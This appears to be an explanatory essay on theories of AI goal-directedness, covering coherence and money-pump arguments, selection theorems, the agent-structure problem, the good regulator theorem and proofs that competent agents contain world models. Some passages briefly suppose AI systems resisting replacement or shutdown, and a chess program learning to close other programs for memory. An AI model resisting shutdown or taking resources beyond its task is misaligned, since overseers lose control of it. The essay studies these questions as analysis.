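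In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt and colleagues measured a narrower property, how far a model uses its abilities towards a goal it has been given. They tested the abilities separately on sub-tasks, then compared the model's performance on the whole task with what those abilities should have made possible. Suppose a model can look up any supplier's price correctly. If it is told to buy from the cheapest of twenty suppliers and checks only eight, it has the ability it needs but has not fully used it towards the goal.

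The tasks required gathering information, mental effort and carrying out a plan, and the models came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed in this sense. A model's goal-directedness was fairly stable across tasks and differed from its performance, and motivational prompts changed it only moderately.

A consistent chooser could score badly on such a test. Someone may rank twenty suppliers consistently when asked about them in pairs and still not bother to check the last twelve prices. A high score shows that a model works hard at the goal it was given, but not that it would keep that goal if its instructions changed or resist someone who wanted to replace it. Warnings about advanced AI concern that kind of persistence.

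Testing whether an agent is pursuing a goal requires changing its circumstances and seeing what stays the same. Suppose box A contains an apple, and someone moves the apple to box B. An agent that always chooses box A will still take box A, while one that wants the apple will take box B. If the usual route to the apple closes, the agent that wants it will look for another, and may give something up for information that helps only with that search. Similarly, a robot that wants to twitch will try to stop someone from switching it off, while a robot that merely twitches will not.

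Even a clear result of this kind would have limits, because agents can pursue a goal in one domain and ignore everything outside it. Chess programs have played better than any human for decades and find plans that no human would. One of Shah's readers pointed out that nobody has seen one shut down the other programs on a computer to free memory for a deeper search, although that would help it win. Another reader described how a program that learns could learn to do this by accident. If it searched very widely early in the game, the computer might run out of memory, and the operating system might close other programs to make room. The chess program would then play better, and training would reinforce the wide early search, although the program had no representation of the other programs.

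## From what performs best to what training produces

Yudkowsky's reply to Shah depends on the claim that training eliminates strategies that run in circles. The money-pump argument needs a similar claim, because it shows at most that an agent with certain preferences does worse than it could, and a system can go on doing so for as long as nothing corrects or replaces it. In his programme on selection theorems, Wentworth tries to work out what evolution, markets and neural network training would actually produce.

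### What a selection theorem is

*Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) begins by asking for the type signature of an agent. In programming, a function's type signature is the kinds of data it takes in and gives out. A function that adds 1 and a function that doubles have the same type signature, because each turns a number into a number. For an agent, the question is what kinds of things its goals and world model are.

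Wentworth divides the question into representation, interfaces and embedding. Representation covers the agent's main components and the data structure that could represent each. Interfaces are what passes between the components, and between the agent and its environment. Embedding is how this abstract description relates to the physical system, such as a brain or the parameters of a neural network. Theorists usually represent a goal as a utility function, though Wentworth thinks this is not quite right. They disagree about what the function should apply to, with economists applying it to the outcomes of bets and AI researchers to states of the world or whole histories. Wentworth suggests that human goals concern things people infer and cannot observe directly, such as their child's happiness.

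A selection theorem is a result about which type signatures a selection process favours across a broad class of environments. It typically assumes some parts of the type signature and derives others. Wentworth's standard example is the coherence results, which assume that the agent interacts with the world only through bets whose outcomes are specified in advance, and conclude that any undominated agent behaves as if it had a utility function and a probability distribution. Thornley disputed this conclusion in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023).

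By Wentworth's definition, a selection theorem doesn't have to mention selection. It may show only that one strategy dominates another, in which case he says we would expect selection to favour the better strategy "all else equal". Thomas Kwa, who reviewed Wentworth's essay two years later, drew the stricter lesson that any argument about coherence should end in a claim about selection. Levine cautiously writes that competition may, over time, favour agents that look like maximisers.

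### From dominated to selected against

"All else equal" covers a good deal. Before a selection process removes a cycle or a preference gap, four things have to happen:

1. The system meets the trades that exploit the flaw, and meets them while the process is still shaping it.
2. It accepts those trades, where it could have refused them by remembering what it had already turned down.
3. The loss affects whatever the process measures, which may not be what the system itself prefers.
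4. The process has a more consistent alternative available, and the difference between the two is large enough to outweigh luck and their other differences.

Gustafsson's argument requires none of these, because a merely possible money pump is enough for it.

*Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022), an introduction to Wentworth's programme, gives an example where all four conditions hold. A developer has two prototypes of a robot that mops and polishes floors. The first judges a room cleanest with polish until it has applied the polish, then judges it cleanest without, so it keeps applying polish and removing it. The second polishes the floor and moves on to the next room. The developer can see the loop, cares about clean floors and has a better robot available, so they discard the first prototype. Evolution, markets and gradient descent meet the four conditions less reliably.

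### Natural selection

Natural selection favours heritable traits that lead to more surviving descendants. Small disadvantages add up over many generations. If half of a population has a habit that reduces an animal's offspring by 1 per cent, fewer than one animal in a hundred will have the habit after 500 generations. But chance also changes how common a trait is, and in a small population it outweighs small disadvantages. As a rule of thumb, selection can't reliably remove a disadvantage much smaller than one divided by twice the population size, which is 0.05 per cent for a thousand animals.

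An animal that circled endlessly between three feeding sites would waste energy, and selection would probably remove the habit. But the same cyclic preferences could be harmless if the animal never faced all three choices in a row. Suppose it prefers berries to nuts in spring, nuts to roots in summer, and roots to berries in autumn. As long as each pair of foods is available only in its own season, the animal never gives up food to go around the cycle. A preference gap is less harmful than a cycle. An animal that sticks with whichever of two equally nourishing foods it has found loses something only if the other food would have led it to a better one.

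The third condition is also an obstacle. An animal is exploitable by its own preferences if a trickster can repeatedly take away something it enjoys. But natural selection would not remove this weakness if the animal still had as many offspring as before.

### Markets

A market selects traders by wealth, since those who lose money have less to trade with. Markets meet the first condition better than evolution does, because other traders are looking for people to exploit. A trader who loses 1 per cent of their money on each trip around a cycle of trades has half of it left after 69 trips.

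However, traders can exploit only the mistakes they can find. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one character accepts that a system you can't pump is agent-like, but only "with respect to you", since somebody with better information might still pump it. Traders also have difficulty exploiting preference gaps, because anyone who follows Thornley's rule avoids the loss. A trader with gaps may still grow poorer relative to competitors who take every available gain.

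Markets also don't reward consistency in itself. The Kelly criterion, a rule from gambling theory, describes which bettors grow rich in the long run. Wentworth points out in *Some Existing Selection Theorems* (2021) that it is unusual because it is specifically about selection. It shows that those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth will come to dominate wherever its assumptions hold, but gives no reason why anyone ought to do so.

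Two traders make repeated even-money bets on heads with a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The first wants as much money as possible on average, and so stakes everything on every toss. This trader's expected wealth grows by 20 per cent per toss, but after ten tosses there is a 99.4 per cent chance that they have lost everything. The second follows the Kelly criterion and stakes a fifth of their wealth each time. If 60 of the first 100 tosses are heads, the second trader will have about seven and a half times the original sum. Both traders maximise expected utility and neither can be money-pumped, but the first is almost certain to be eliminated from the market because they care only about average wealth.

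Wentworth distrusts the existing theorems mainly because the market as a whole is very hard to exploit even though its preferences depend on its history. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he described a group of traders who together hold 100 shares of Apple and 100 of Google, and later hold 150 of each. If the trading left most of the wealth with people who like Google, the group might now give two Apple shares for one Google share, but it might give only one if the trading had gone differently.

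Wentworth argues that the theorems fail here because they implicitly assume that an agent's preferences don't depend on its past. He thinks this is also why humans have no utility function, even though evolution should have favoured undominated agents, and he notes that agents trained by reinforcement learning on games often have internal state too. He further objects that the proofs assume a measurable resource such as money, and he would prefer a proof that derives the existence of such a resource. Biologists speak of reproductive fitness, for instance, but no physical quantity in the animal corresponds to it directly.

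He proposes changing the mathematics whenever a real system fails to fit it. Mathematicians often make progress this way, but it weakens the programme as a source of predictions. If every system that doesn't fit a theorem leads to a new theorem, it is hard to say what observation would count against the programme as a whole.

### Gradient descent

Gradient descent is the procedure that trains neural networks. Developers first choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the network did on an example. Gradient descent then calculates how a small change in each of the network's parameters would change the loss, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Networks do not have to compete with each other, so even a flaw that raises the loss only slightly affects the parameters each time it occurs. This selection is strong, but it acts only on behavior in situations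 that come up in training.

Suppose a developer trains the mopping robot and gives its network just two parameters, u and v. On an unpolished floor, the robot applies polish with probability σ(u) and otherwise waits. On a polished floor, it strips the polish with probability σ(v) and otherwise moves on. Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Each training episode starts with an unpolished floor and ends after one action, and the loss is low if the robot polished:

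L = −log σ(u), so ∂L/∂u = σ(u) − 1 and ∂L/∂v = 0.

Let u start at 0 and v at 2. The untrained robot polishes half the time, and on a polished floor it would strip the polish 88 per cent of the time. Training raises u until the robot polishes almost every floor it sees. But the loss doesn't depend on v, so v is still 2 after a million episodes. On its first full day at work, the robot polishes a floor, strips it and polishes it again, like the faulty prototype described earlier, despite its nearly perfect training record.

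Longer episodes would fix the fault. If each episode lasted two actions and the loss depended on the floor's final condition, a robot that polished the floor and then stripped it would get a high loss, and gradient descent would lower v. This supports Yudkowsky's argument for tasks that take many steps and are graded at the end, but not for choices that no graded task contains. Few training tasks involve choices like trading kayaks for generators.

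A different network would also fix the inconsistency. Suppose the robot had a single parameter w for how much it likes polish, so that it applied polish with probability σ(w) and stripped it with probability σ(−w). Training on unpolished floors alone would then stop it stripping polished ones. The two robots have the same training and the same score, so whether the inconsistency survives depends only on how their networks are built. When training never includes the trades that would expose an inconsistency, a prediction of coherence therefore has to rely on facts about architecture, which the argument was supposed to do without. Real networks use most of their parameters in many situations, so they probably lie somewhere between the two robots. That could be why Mazeika and colleagues found fairly consistent choices in models that nobody had traded with.

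Preference gaps survive training under similar conditions. Reinforcement learning scores results, and a model that won't pass through one result to reach a higher-scoring one will lose points. Where two results have the same score, or the training doesn't score them, a gap between them doesn't lower the model's score.

The loss for a base language model measures how well it predicts text, and minimising it can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose that the writers in the training text are split as in Condorcet's voting paradox, so that two thirds of them prefer jazz to blues, two thirds blues to soul, and two thirds soul to jazz. When nothing in a passage identifies the writer, the model with the lowest loss reproduces these proportions, so its own preferences form a cycle. A model without a cycle must give at least one of the three majority answers a probability of no more than a half, and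 its average loss on that question is then at least 0.08 bits higher. Training therefore favours a cycle in this case, the opposite of what the money-pump argument predicts, because the loss depends on how closely the model matches the writers and not on what it could lose in a trade.

### Whether agent-like behaviour requires agent-like internals

Even if training always selected against dominated strategies, that would establish only how a system behaves. Wentworth also wants to know about its internal structure, because researchers hope to find goals and world models by looking inside trained networks. Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, a question now known as the agent-structure problem.

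*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022) explains the version for which Kwa had offered a $5,000 bounty. The hope is to show that a system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small share of their possible states very probably contains a world model and a search process. A search process here is a part that accepts a goal from a fairly broad range, returns a plan, and exchanges almost nothing else with the rest of the system. Wentworth gives the coherence theorems and the good regulator theorem "zero credit" on this problem because they show only that a system behaves as if it had such parts.

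Alex Flint tested the idea with counterexamples. A virus can steer a population towards coughing without planning anything. Others replied that the virus doesn't do this robustly, since people develop immunity and invent vaccines. Flint's harder case is an algorithm that starts with some plan, samples many possible models of the world, and improves the plan a little against each, giving more weight to models that fit the evidence better. It should arrive at the same plan as an agent that first worked out its beliefs and then planned, but it never stores those beliefs, so someone reading its memory would not find them. Flint thought the interesting result to prove would be that the most efficient version has to keep modelling and planning separate.

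The simplest counterexample is a giant lookup table that lists the right action for every sequence of observations. It behaves exactly as well as the agent it copies but contains no goals, plans or beliefs, even if an agent was needed to fill in the rows.

Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, proposes two ways to exclude such tables. The first is to limit the length of the system's description. If a system can observe any of ten things at each step, a table for 20 steps needs 10²⁰ rows, whereas a program that works out its actions stays the same length however long it runs. The limit has to be loose enough to admit a real agent, since nothing very short performs well. The second is to demand good performance in a wider range of environments, because a finite table has no rows for situations its maker left out. A wider range also helps exclude simpler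 systems. If every environment is a maze without loops, a program that always follows the left-hand wall will solve them all.

Altair hopes for a function that takes a system's size, running time and performance and returns the minimum amount of agent structure it must have. Nobody has yet defined "amount of agent structure". *Agent structure problem*, a reference page, calls the idea a pre-formal conjecture, and Altair says it is not yet even a conjecture.

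Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, proved something more modest. Suppose a program has given the right output for a number of test inputs. A table that reproduced those answers would need an entry for each input and each output. If the table has N entries in total, and the i-th distinct entry appears nᵢ times, then even with the best possible compression it takes up at least

Σ nᵢ log₂(N/nᵢ) bits.

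A lookup table with N entries, all different, needs N log₂ N bits. A program 10,000 bits long that passes 502 tests with 1,004 different inputs and outputs can't be a lookup table, because the table alone would need about 10,011 bits. Harwood calls this a very weak selection theorem. It rules out a table but doesn't establish what the program does instead.

Readers of Harwood's proof pointed out that most real programs mix calculation with lookup. A program might reduce a number to its last digit and then look up the square of that digit in a table with ten rows. Harwood counts this as really computing the function, since it works for every input. This mixed case is probably the relevant one for language models. They are far too small to hold a row for every possible prompt, but they could still either plan or choose among a large stock of simple routines. A March 2026 post on the online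 forum LessWrong, listed under *Agent-Structure Problem*, describes language models in its title as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits.

### Few theorems, and perhaps the wrong subject

Wentworth expected that newcomers could contribute quickly and that a few fundamental theorems would eventually cover most of the subject. Two years later, Kwa wrote in a review that he had seen little research of this kind since, and suggested that the problem may be too hard for the field at present. LessWrong's *Selection Theorems* supports his observation. It lists 20 posts, most of them explanations, proposals or questions, with none between March 2023 and December 2024. The next two posts explain a theorem by Richens and Everitt on world models. The list omits work that nobody tagged, but if researchers had proved many theorems under Wentworth's programme, some would surely appear there.

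A sympathetic review of Wentworth's essay by DragonGod raises a different doubt. DragonGod's model for a good selection theorem is a result from computer science. Any program that sorts a list of n items by comparing pairs needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which means 22 for a list of ten. The proof doesn't depend on the hardware or programming language, but it does assume that the program sorts by comparison, so it doesn't apply to programs that sort in other ways.

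DragonGod thinks that "agent" may be an assumption of this kind. Base language models are powerful, but they don't fit the usual picture of an agent as something with goals that acts on an environment. One can describe a calculator as an agent too, but that doesn't help predict what it will do. If the first very capable systems come mostly from training on prediction, theorems about agents might not apply to them. He proposes studying artefacts in general, meaning whatever an optimisation process produces, and asking which properties a given objective selects for. Such a theorem would have to start from the objective, and developers have changed the objectives they use several times since he wrote.

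## The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby's theorem is about regulators that keep some outcome as steady as possible. It involves neither preferences nor a process of selection. The theorem is narrower than the paper's title, which claims that such regulators must be models of what they regulate. If that were so, any system good enough at its job would need a model of its surroundings. Later writers have tried to close the gap between the theorem and the title.

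### The theorem and its proof

Conant and Ashby work with three variables. S is the state of the system, such as the positions of the aircraft around an airport and the fuel left in their tanks. R is the regulator's action, and Z is the outcome. A fixed rule ψ determines the outcome from the other two, so Z = ψ(R, S). The system's state varies at random, and the regulator's policy p(R | S) gives the probability of each action in each state.

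A regulator succeeds if it makes the outcome predictable. Conant and Ashby measured unpredictability by entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), which is roughly the average number of bits needed to report which outcome occurred. Entropy is 0 if the outcome is always the same and 1 if there are only two possible outcomes and they are equally likely. They preferred it to the average size of the error because it also works for outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl. A regulator is optimal if its policy gives the lowest possible entropy.

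The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always does the same thing in the same state of the system, so its action is a function of that state, R = h(S).

To see why, suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to a different outcome, z₂, and that z₁ is at least as common overall as z₂. If the regulator always took the action leading to z₁ in that state, z₁ would become more common and z₂ rarer. This shift would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and so lower its entropy, which means the regulator wasn't optimal after all. Every action that an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. If there are several such actions, the regulator can always take the same one without changing any outcome. Conant and Ashby call a regulator that does this the simplest.

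*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024) gives an example with three equally likely states. If the regulator chooses its action at random in one of them, it produces one outcome five times in six and another the rest of the time, so the outcome's entropy is 0.65 bits. If it always takes the better action in that state, the entropy falls to zero.

### Two cases with a single bit

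Let S be the result of a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, and let the regulator also choose 0 or 1. In the first case, Z is 0 if the two match and 1 if they differ.

| Policy | Outcome | Entropy of Z |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | Same as S | 1 bit |
| Always 1 | Opposite of S | 1 bit |
| Copy S | Always 0 | 0 bits |
| Do the opposite of S | Always 1 | 0 bits |

An optimal regulator must track the coin, and anyone who knows its policy can read the state of the system from its action. (The proof assumes, for convenience, that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. This fails even here, since one of them always produces 0 and the other always produces 1, but Harwood has since proved the result without that assumption.)

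Now suppose that Z depends only on R, so the outcome is whatever the regulator chose. Always choosing 0 is optimal, and copying the coin gives the highest possible entropy. The constant action is still a function of S, with h(0) = h(1) = 0, so the theorem holds, but this "model" carries no information about the coin.

Both regulators are as good and as simple as possible, and they differ only because their tasks differ. Most real tasks fall between the two. A lock keeper who opens a sluice whenever the river passes a mark has to tell high water from low, but doesn't need to know anything else about the river.

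### Why the slogan claims more than the proof

Conant and Ashby acknowledge that the word "every" in their title is too strong. A regulator that tosses a coin to choose between two equally effective actions can be optimal without being a function of the system's state. They dismiss such regulators as unnecessarily complex. But their idea of simplicity excludes only needless randomness, so if the regulator's action made no difference to the outcome, a regulator that copied the system's state would also count as simplest.

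The word "model" is a bigger problem. The paper's abstract claims an isomorphism, normally a one-to-one match, but h may send every state to the same action. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof assumes the regulator knows S perfectly. A regulator that repeats whatever state it sees therefore counts as a model, however complicated the system is. In the exclusive-or case, the regulator could be a wire, which carries the coin's present state but can't predict anything, so it is not a world model in the sense used here.

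The proof also doesn't require the regulator to be good in the ordinary sense. Harwood borrows an example from Daniel Scholten, who wrote a primer on the theorem, of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F. It counts as a good regulator because the outcome is entirely predictable. The theorem would not apply to a regulator that copied the coin nine times in ten, because it isn't optimal, even though it would get the entropy down to 0.47 bits. This seriously limits the theorem's use for making predictions about AI systems, which are rarely optimal at anything.

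Ordinary thermostats don't fit well either. They respond to error in the outcome, Z, whereas the regulator in the proof responds only to S. Conant and Ashby considered regulation by error primitive. When a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver generate more heat, but nerves in the skin usually detect cold air first, so the cow responds before its blood temperature has fallen. They argued that regulation by error can never reduce the entropy to zero, because an error has to occur before the regulator can respond.

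A commenter on Harwood's later essay, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, objected that a thermostat regulates perfectly well without modelling anything, and asked for a practical example of the theorem. Harwood replied that the theorem is a toy model and that he probably couldn't find an example that met all the commenter's objections.

Other researchers are divided on the theorem. The paper *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) calls Conant and Ashby's idea inspiring but says the theorem is of little immediate use for neural networks, because its premises are very unlikely to hold in the real world. Richens and colleagues, who proved the recent theorems about world models, also criticise it. But *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which argues that having an internal model isn't enough for consciousness, accepts without question that good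 regulators must have one.

### Remembering before the task is clear

Wentworth's repair has two steps. He first replaces the regulator's perfect knowledge of S with evidence about it, X, and has the regulator maximise expected utility instead of minimising entropy. Suppose that S is whether it will rain tomorrow, and X is this morning's weather readings. The best action depends only on the probability of rain given the readings. If two sets of readings both imply a 30 per cent chance, the same actions are optimal after each. The simplest optimal regulator therefore behaves as if it had calculated the probability and then discarded the readings.

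Wentworth wasn't sure that this also held for entropy, where the best action after one reading can depend on what the regulator does after others. If a heater always brings the room to 15 degrees after one reading and 25 after another, the temperature is predictable given the reading but not overall. In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood proves that the result holds for entropy. He stresses that it is still only about behaviour, since a regulator could act this way without calculating a probability.

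The second step is meant to show something about the regulator's internal structure. The regulator sees X, stores something about it in a memory M, and only then receives further information, Y, which determines the task. It has to choose its action from M and Y alone.

In the weather example, suppose the task is always to decide whether to carry an umbrella, and carrying one is best when the chance of rain is above 40 per cent. The regulator then needs to remember only whether the chance was above 40 per cent. Suppose instead that in the afternoon someone will offer it a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price it can't know in advance. It should buy the ticket if the probability of rain is higher than the price in dollars. If one morning's readings imply a 30 per cent chance of rain and another's imply 35, it should buy a 32-cent ticket only on the second day, so it must have stored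 something different on the two mornings.

The same argument applies to any two different probabilities, since some price lies between them. Two mornings that imply the same probability call for the same decision at every price, so the regulator need not distinguish them. If it stores as little as possible, its memory states will match the probabilities one to one. It could store them as percentages, as odds or as the position of a dial.

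Wentworth's general result has four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- Some of the information arrives early, and the regulator must keep it until the time comes to act.
- Storing information is costly, so it stores the minimum.
- The possible tasks are varied enough that, for any two different sets of probabilities over the system's states, at least one task calls for different behaviour.

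Under these conditions, the information the regulator stores is equivalent to the probabilities of the system's states, given the regulator's observations.

This rules out the empty model. A regulator whose outcome depends only on its own action can ignore the coin. But if it might face the exclusive-or task, and will learn which task it faces only after it can no longer see the coin, it has to remember how the coin landed.

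The argument depends largely on memory being limited. A regulator with unlimited memory could keep the morning's readings word for word and still make the best decision, whatever the price. Its memory would contain the probability of rain only implicitly, in the readings, and few people would call a list of readings a model of the weather.

The assumption of expected-utility maximisation is less troubling than the difficulty of proving it might suggest. The utility can be a score that a developer assigns, so the regulator needn't have preferences of its own.

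One can apply the result to a neural network by treating its training data as X, its parameters as M and the user's prompt as Y. A reader of Wentworth's essay concluded that networks trained on very complex, open-ended tasks will build, remember and use models of their environments. This conclusion has some support, because a large language model's parameters usually take up far less space than its training text, and its users ask for many different things. But gradient descent minimises the loss rather than the information stored, and the resulting networks are not optimal. Nobody has shown that the tasks are varied enough to require every detail of a model. The theorem therefore gives a good reason to look for world models in neural networks, but it doesn't prove that they are there.

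### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a related result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham (1976) set out in *The internal model principle of control theory*. Suppose a car on cruise control needs 10 per cent more throttle to climb a steady hill. If the controller adds 2 per cent for each kilometre per hour below the set speed, the car will settle 5 km/h too slow, because the controller adds throttle only when there is a shortfall. Engineers solve this with an integrator, which keeps a running total of past shortfalls and sets the throttle accordingly. Once the car is back at the set speed, the total stops changing and the controller keeps supplying the extra 10 per cent. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) describes the integrator as a familiar case of the general rule that a good controller contains a model of whatever generates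 the signals it has to track. A controller that responds only to errors receives no input when there are none, so it has to produce the matching signal itself.

The internal model principle comes closer to a claim about internal structure than Conant and Ashby's theorem, because the controller's states must change in step with the outside world. But it assumes perfect regulation, and Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, find one of the standard assumptions hard to motivate. In his explainer *The Internal Model Principle*, Harwood notes that the match between controller and environment can be trivial, since any two systems match if each is described as having a single state. The theorem's conditions prevent this for some systems but not all. The model also covers only influences that the controller can't affect. The integrator's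 total matches the slope of the hill, but unlike a world model, it doesn't predict what the car would do at a different throttle setting.

### Models that an observer ascribes

Researchers in artificial life, who build simulations and robots that behave like living things, have many examples of systems that seem to work without models. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described toy vehicles whose light sensors connect directly to their motors. If each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, the vehicle turns towards a lamp without containing anything like a map or a forecast. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, set out to prove a version of Conant and Ashby's claim that could cover such cases.

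"A 'Good Regulator Theorem' for Embodied Agents" describes an agent and its environment as two machines that exchange signals. At each step, the agent's state determines its action, the environment changes and returns a sensor reading, and the agent moves to a new state. An observer chooses which combinations of agent state and environment state count as success, and these form the good set. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains at least one group of combinations that the pair never leaves after entering it. This covers both a thermostat that controls a room and an animal that controls its own temperature. The agent doesn't have to be optimal or simple, or see its whole environment.

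A thermostat can be on or off, and at each step the room warms by one degree if it is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The sensor reports "cold" at 19 degrees or below, "hot" at 21 or above, and nothing in between. The thermostat switches on at "cold" and off at "hot". If it starts on at 19 degrees, the room goes to 20, 21, 20, 19 and repeats this cycle forever, so the thermostat is only ever on at 19 or 20 and off at 20 or 21. An observer can therefore interpret the thermostat as believing, when it is on, that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and when it is off, that the room is at 20 or 21.

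These beliefs change much as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knows that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and heats it for one step, can infer that it is now at 20 or 21. If the sensor reports "hot", the room must be at 21, which fits the belief the thermostat has when it is off. If the sensor reports nothing, the room must be at 20. The thermostat stays on, so its belief is still "19 or 20", which is vaguer than it could be but true. Virgo and colleagues allow this kind of forgetting.

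They prove that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can attribute to it beliefs about its environment that update consistently and always imply that its goal is met. In the proof, the beliefs attributed to the agent in a given state are the list of environment states paired with that state in the group of combinations. If the agent and environment never leave the group, these beliefs update consistently, and if every combination in the group is good, they always imply that the agent's goal is met.

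The theorem applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer has to attribute one unchanging belief to it, roughly that the door and everything else are in some condition in which things will keep going well. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and don't recommend taking it seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue and witness.

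Virgo and colleagues accept artificial life's point that a regulator can work without anyone having designed a model into it, as Braitenberg's vehicles do. They therefore reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that the designer of a regulator must begin by building a model. But the vehicles are not counterexamples to Virgo and colleagues' own theorem, which requires only that an observer could ascribe a model to a regulator, and that model may contain very little.

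This version makes only a weak prediction about capable systems because it is so general that a doorstop counts as having a model, just as a detective does. The two differ in how much the ascribed beliefs depend on the agent's state, but Virgo and colleagues have not yet worked out how to measure that. Their proof also covers only systems without randomness, and they don't think it is obvious how to extend it to systems with randomness.

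The model also depends on the observer's choices, including where the agent ends and its environment begins, and what the agent is trying to do. If the same thermostat also worked in a greenhouse, an observer could equally well say that it had a model of the greenhouse. Virgo and colleagues argue that the choice is not arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system. But an engineer who wanted to know what a particular AI system had learned about its surroundings would learn from the theorem only that some such interpretation exists.

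## Recovering a world model from a competent agent

Under Virgo and colleagues' theorem, even a doorstop counts as having a model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a world model must give the probability of every result of every action, within a stated error. The paper proves that an outsider can recover such a model from any agent that achieves a wide enough range of goals, by observing what the agent does when given each goal. The outsider doesn't need to look inside the agent or know how it was trained.

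### Goals, depth and failure rate

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′ never changes. The agent always sees which state it is in. It can get from any state to any other, though it may need many attempts. This last assumption excludes irreversible events, such as the agent dying or something breaking for good.

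The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states now, at the next step or eventually, and a goal can also require a particular action. Composite goals combine simple ones in sequence or as alternatives, any one of which is enough. In one of the paper's examples, a robot has to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charging station. Either order gives a sequence of three sub-goals, so the goal depth is 3.

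The agent's policy is deterministic but can depend on the whole history so far. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random. The agent's competence is described by a goal depth n and a failure rate δ. For every goal of depth up to n, from every starting state, its regret must be at most δ. If the best possible policy would achieve some goal 50 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.04 must achieve it at least 48 per cent of the time.

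These assumptions concern only what the agent achieves, so the theorem applies whatever the agent's architecture. They also don't require the agent's preferences to be consistent. Richens and colleagues count this as an advantage over von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which they say current AI systems don't satisfy.

### Making the agent commit to a number

Suppose a sticky door opens 70 per cent of the time when a robot pushes it, and an outsider wants to learn this figure from the robot's choices. The outsider gives the robot the goal of pushing the door ten times, returning to it after each attempt, and getting it open either at most k times or more than k times. The robot must commit to one alternative with its first move, for example a push for "at most k" or a knock for "more than k". This first move doesn't count as one of the ten attempts.

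| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better opening move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Knock |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Knock |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Push |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Push |

The outsider sets the goal repeatedly, raising k each time. A robot that chooses well knocks until k reaches 7 and pushes from then on. The outsider then divides 7 by 10 to get the probability.

The proof has to show that the chances in the table depend only on the door, and not on how well the robot finds its way back. Richens and colleagues imagine giving the robot an extra action that returns it to the door at once. An extra option can't lower the best achievable success rate. The real robot can match that rate by walking, since it has unlimited time and can always get back eventually. So the best it can do with either alternative is the chance of that many openings in ten independent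 pushes.

A less competent robot may switch at the wrong point. When δ = 0.5, it may commit to the worse alternative if that is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the outsider's estimate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. It couldn't switch at 5, because that would mean choosing a 15 per cent chance over an 85 per cent one.

In general, let K be the value of k at which the agent switches, and N the number of attempts. The agent's choices on either side of the switch imply that the chance of at least K successes and the chance of at most K successes are both at least (1−δ)/(2−δ). This is one half for a perfect agent and one third for δ = 0.5, so K can't be far into either tail of the distribution. A one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, a standard limit on how often a random quantity falls far from its average, then implies that the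 estimate K/N differs from P by at most √(P(1−P)/(N(1−δ))).

Each attempt takes two sub-goals, getting to the door and pushing it, then seeing a particular result. With the opening move, N attempts make a goal of depth 2N + 1. Rewriting the distance in terms of goal depth gives the theorem:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) ),

where P̂ is the outsider's estimate. The outsider repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. Richens and colleagues note that there is no need to try every k in turn. A search that halves the range each time would need at most five questions per transition for goals with 24 attempts.

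### How accurate the recovered model is

For goals of depth up to 50 and a failure rate of 0.04, the formula gives these limits.

| True probability P | Largest possible error | Error as a share of P |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.103 | 21% |
| 0.1 | 0.062 | 62% |
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 205% |
| 0.001 | 0.0065 | 652% |

The error shrinks as the agent handles deeper goals, and depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed at only a tenth of the best possible rate, has the same error limits at a depth of 471 as the agent in the table has at 50. Over hundreds of attempts, the wrong alternative becomes so unlikely to succeed that even a poor agent has to avoid it.

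Richens and colleagues also state a separate rate for agents with small δ and large n, where the error shrinks like δ/√n plus a term like 1/n. They derive it by approximating the number of successes with a normal distribution, and it is much tighter for very deep goals. At a depth of 10,001, with P = 0.5 and δ = 0.04, the general formula gives a maximum error of 0.007, while the calculation behind the separate rate gives about 0.0008. At a depth of 50, the separate rate is no improvement. It also requires enough attempts for the transition to occur many times and fail to occur many times, so it doesn't help with rare events unless the goals are extremely deep.

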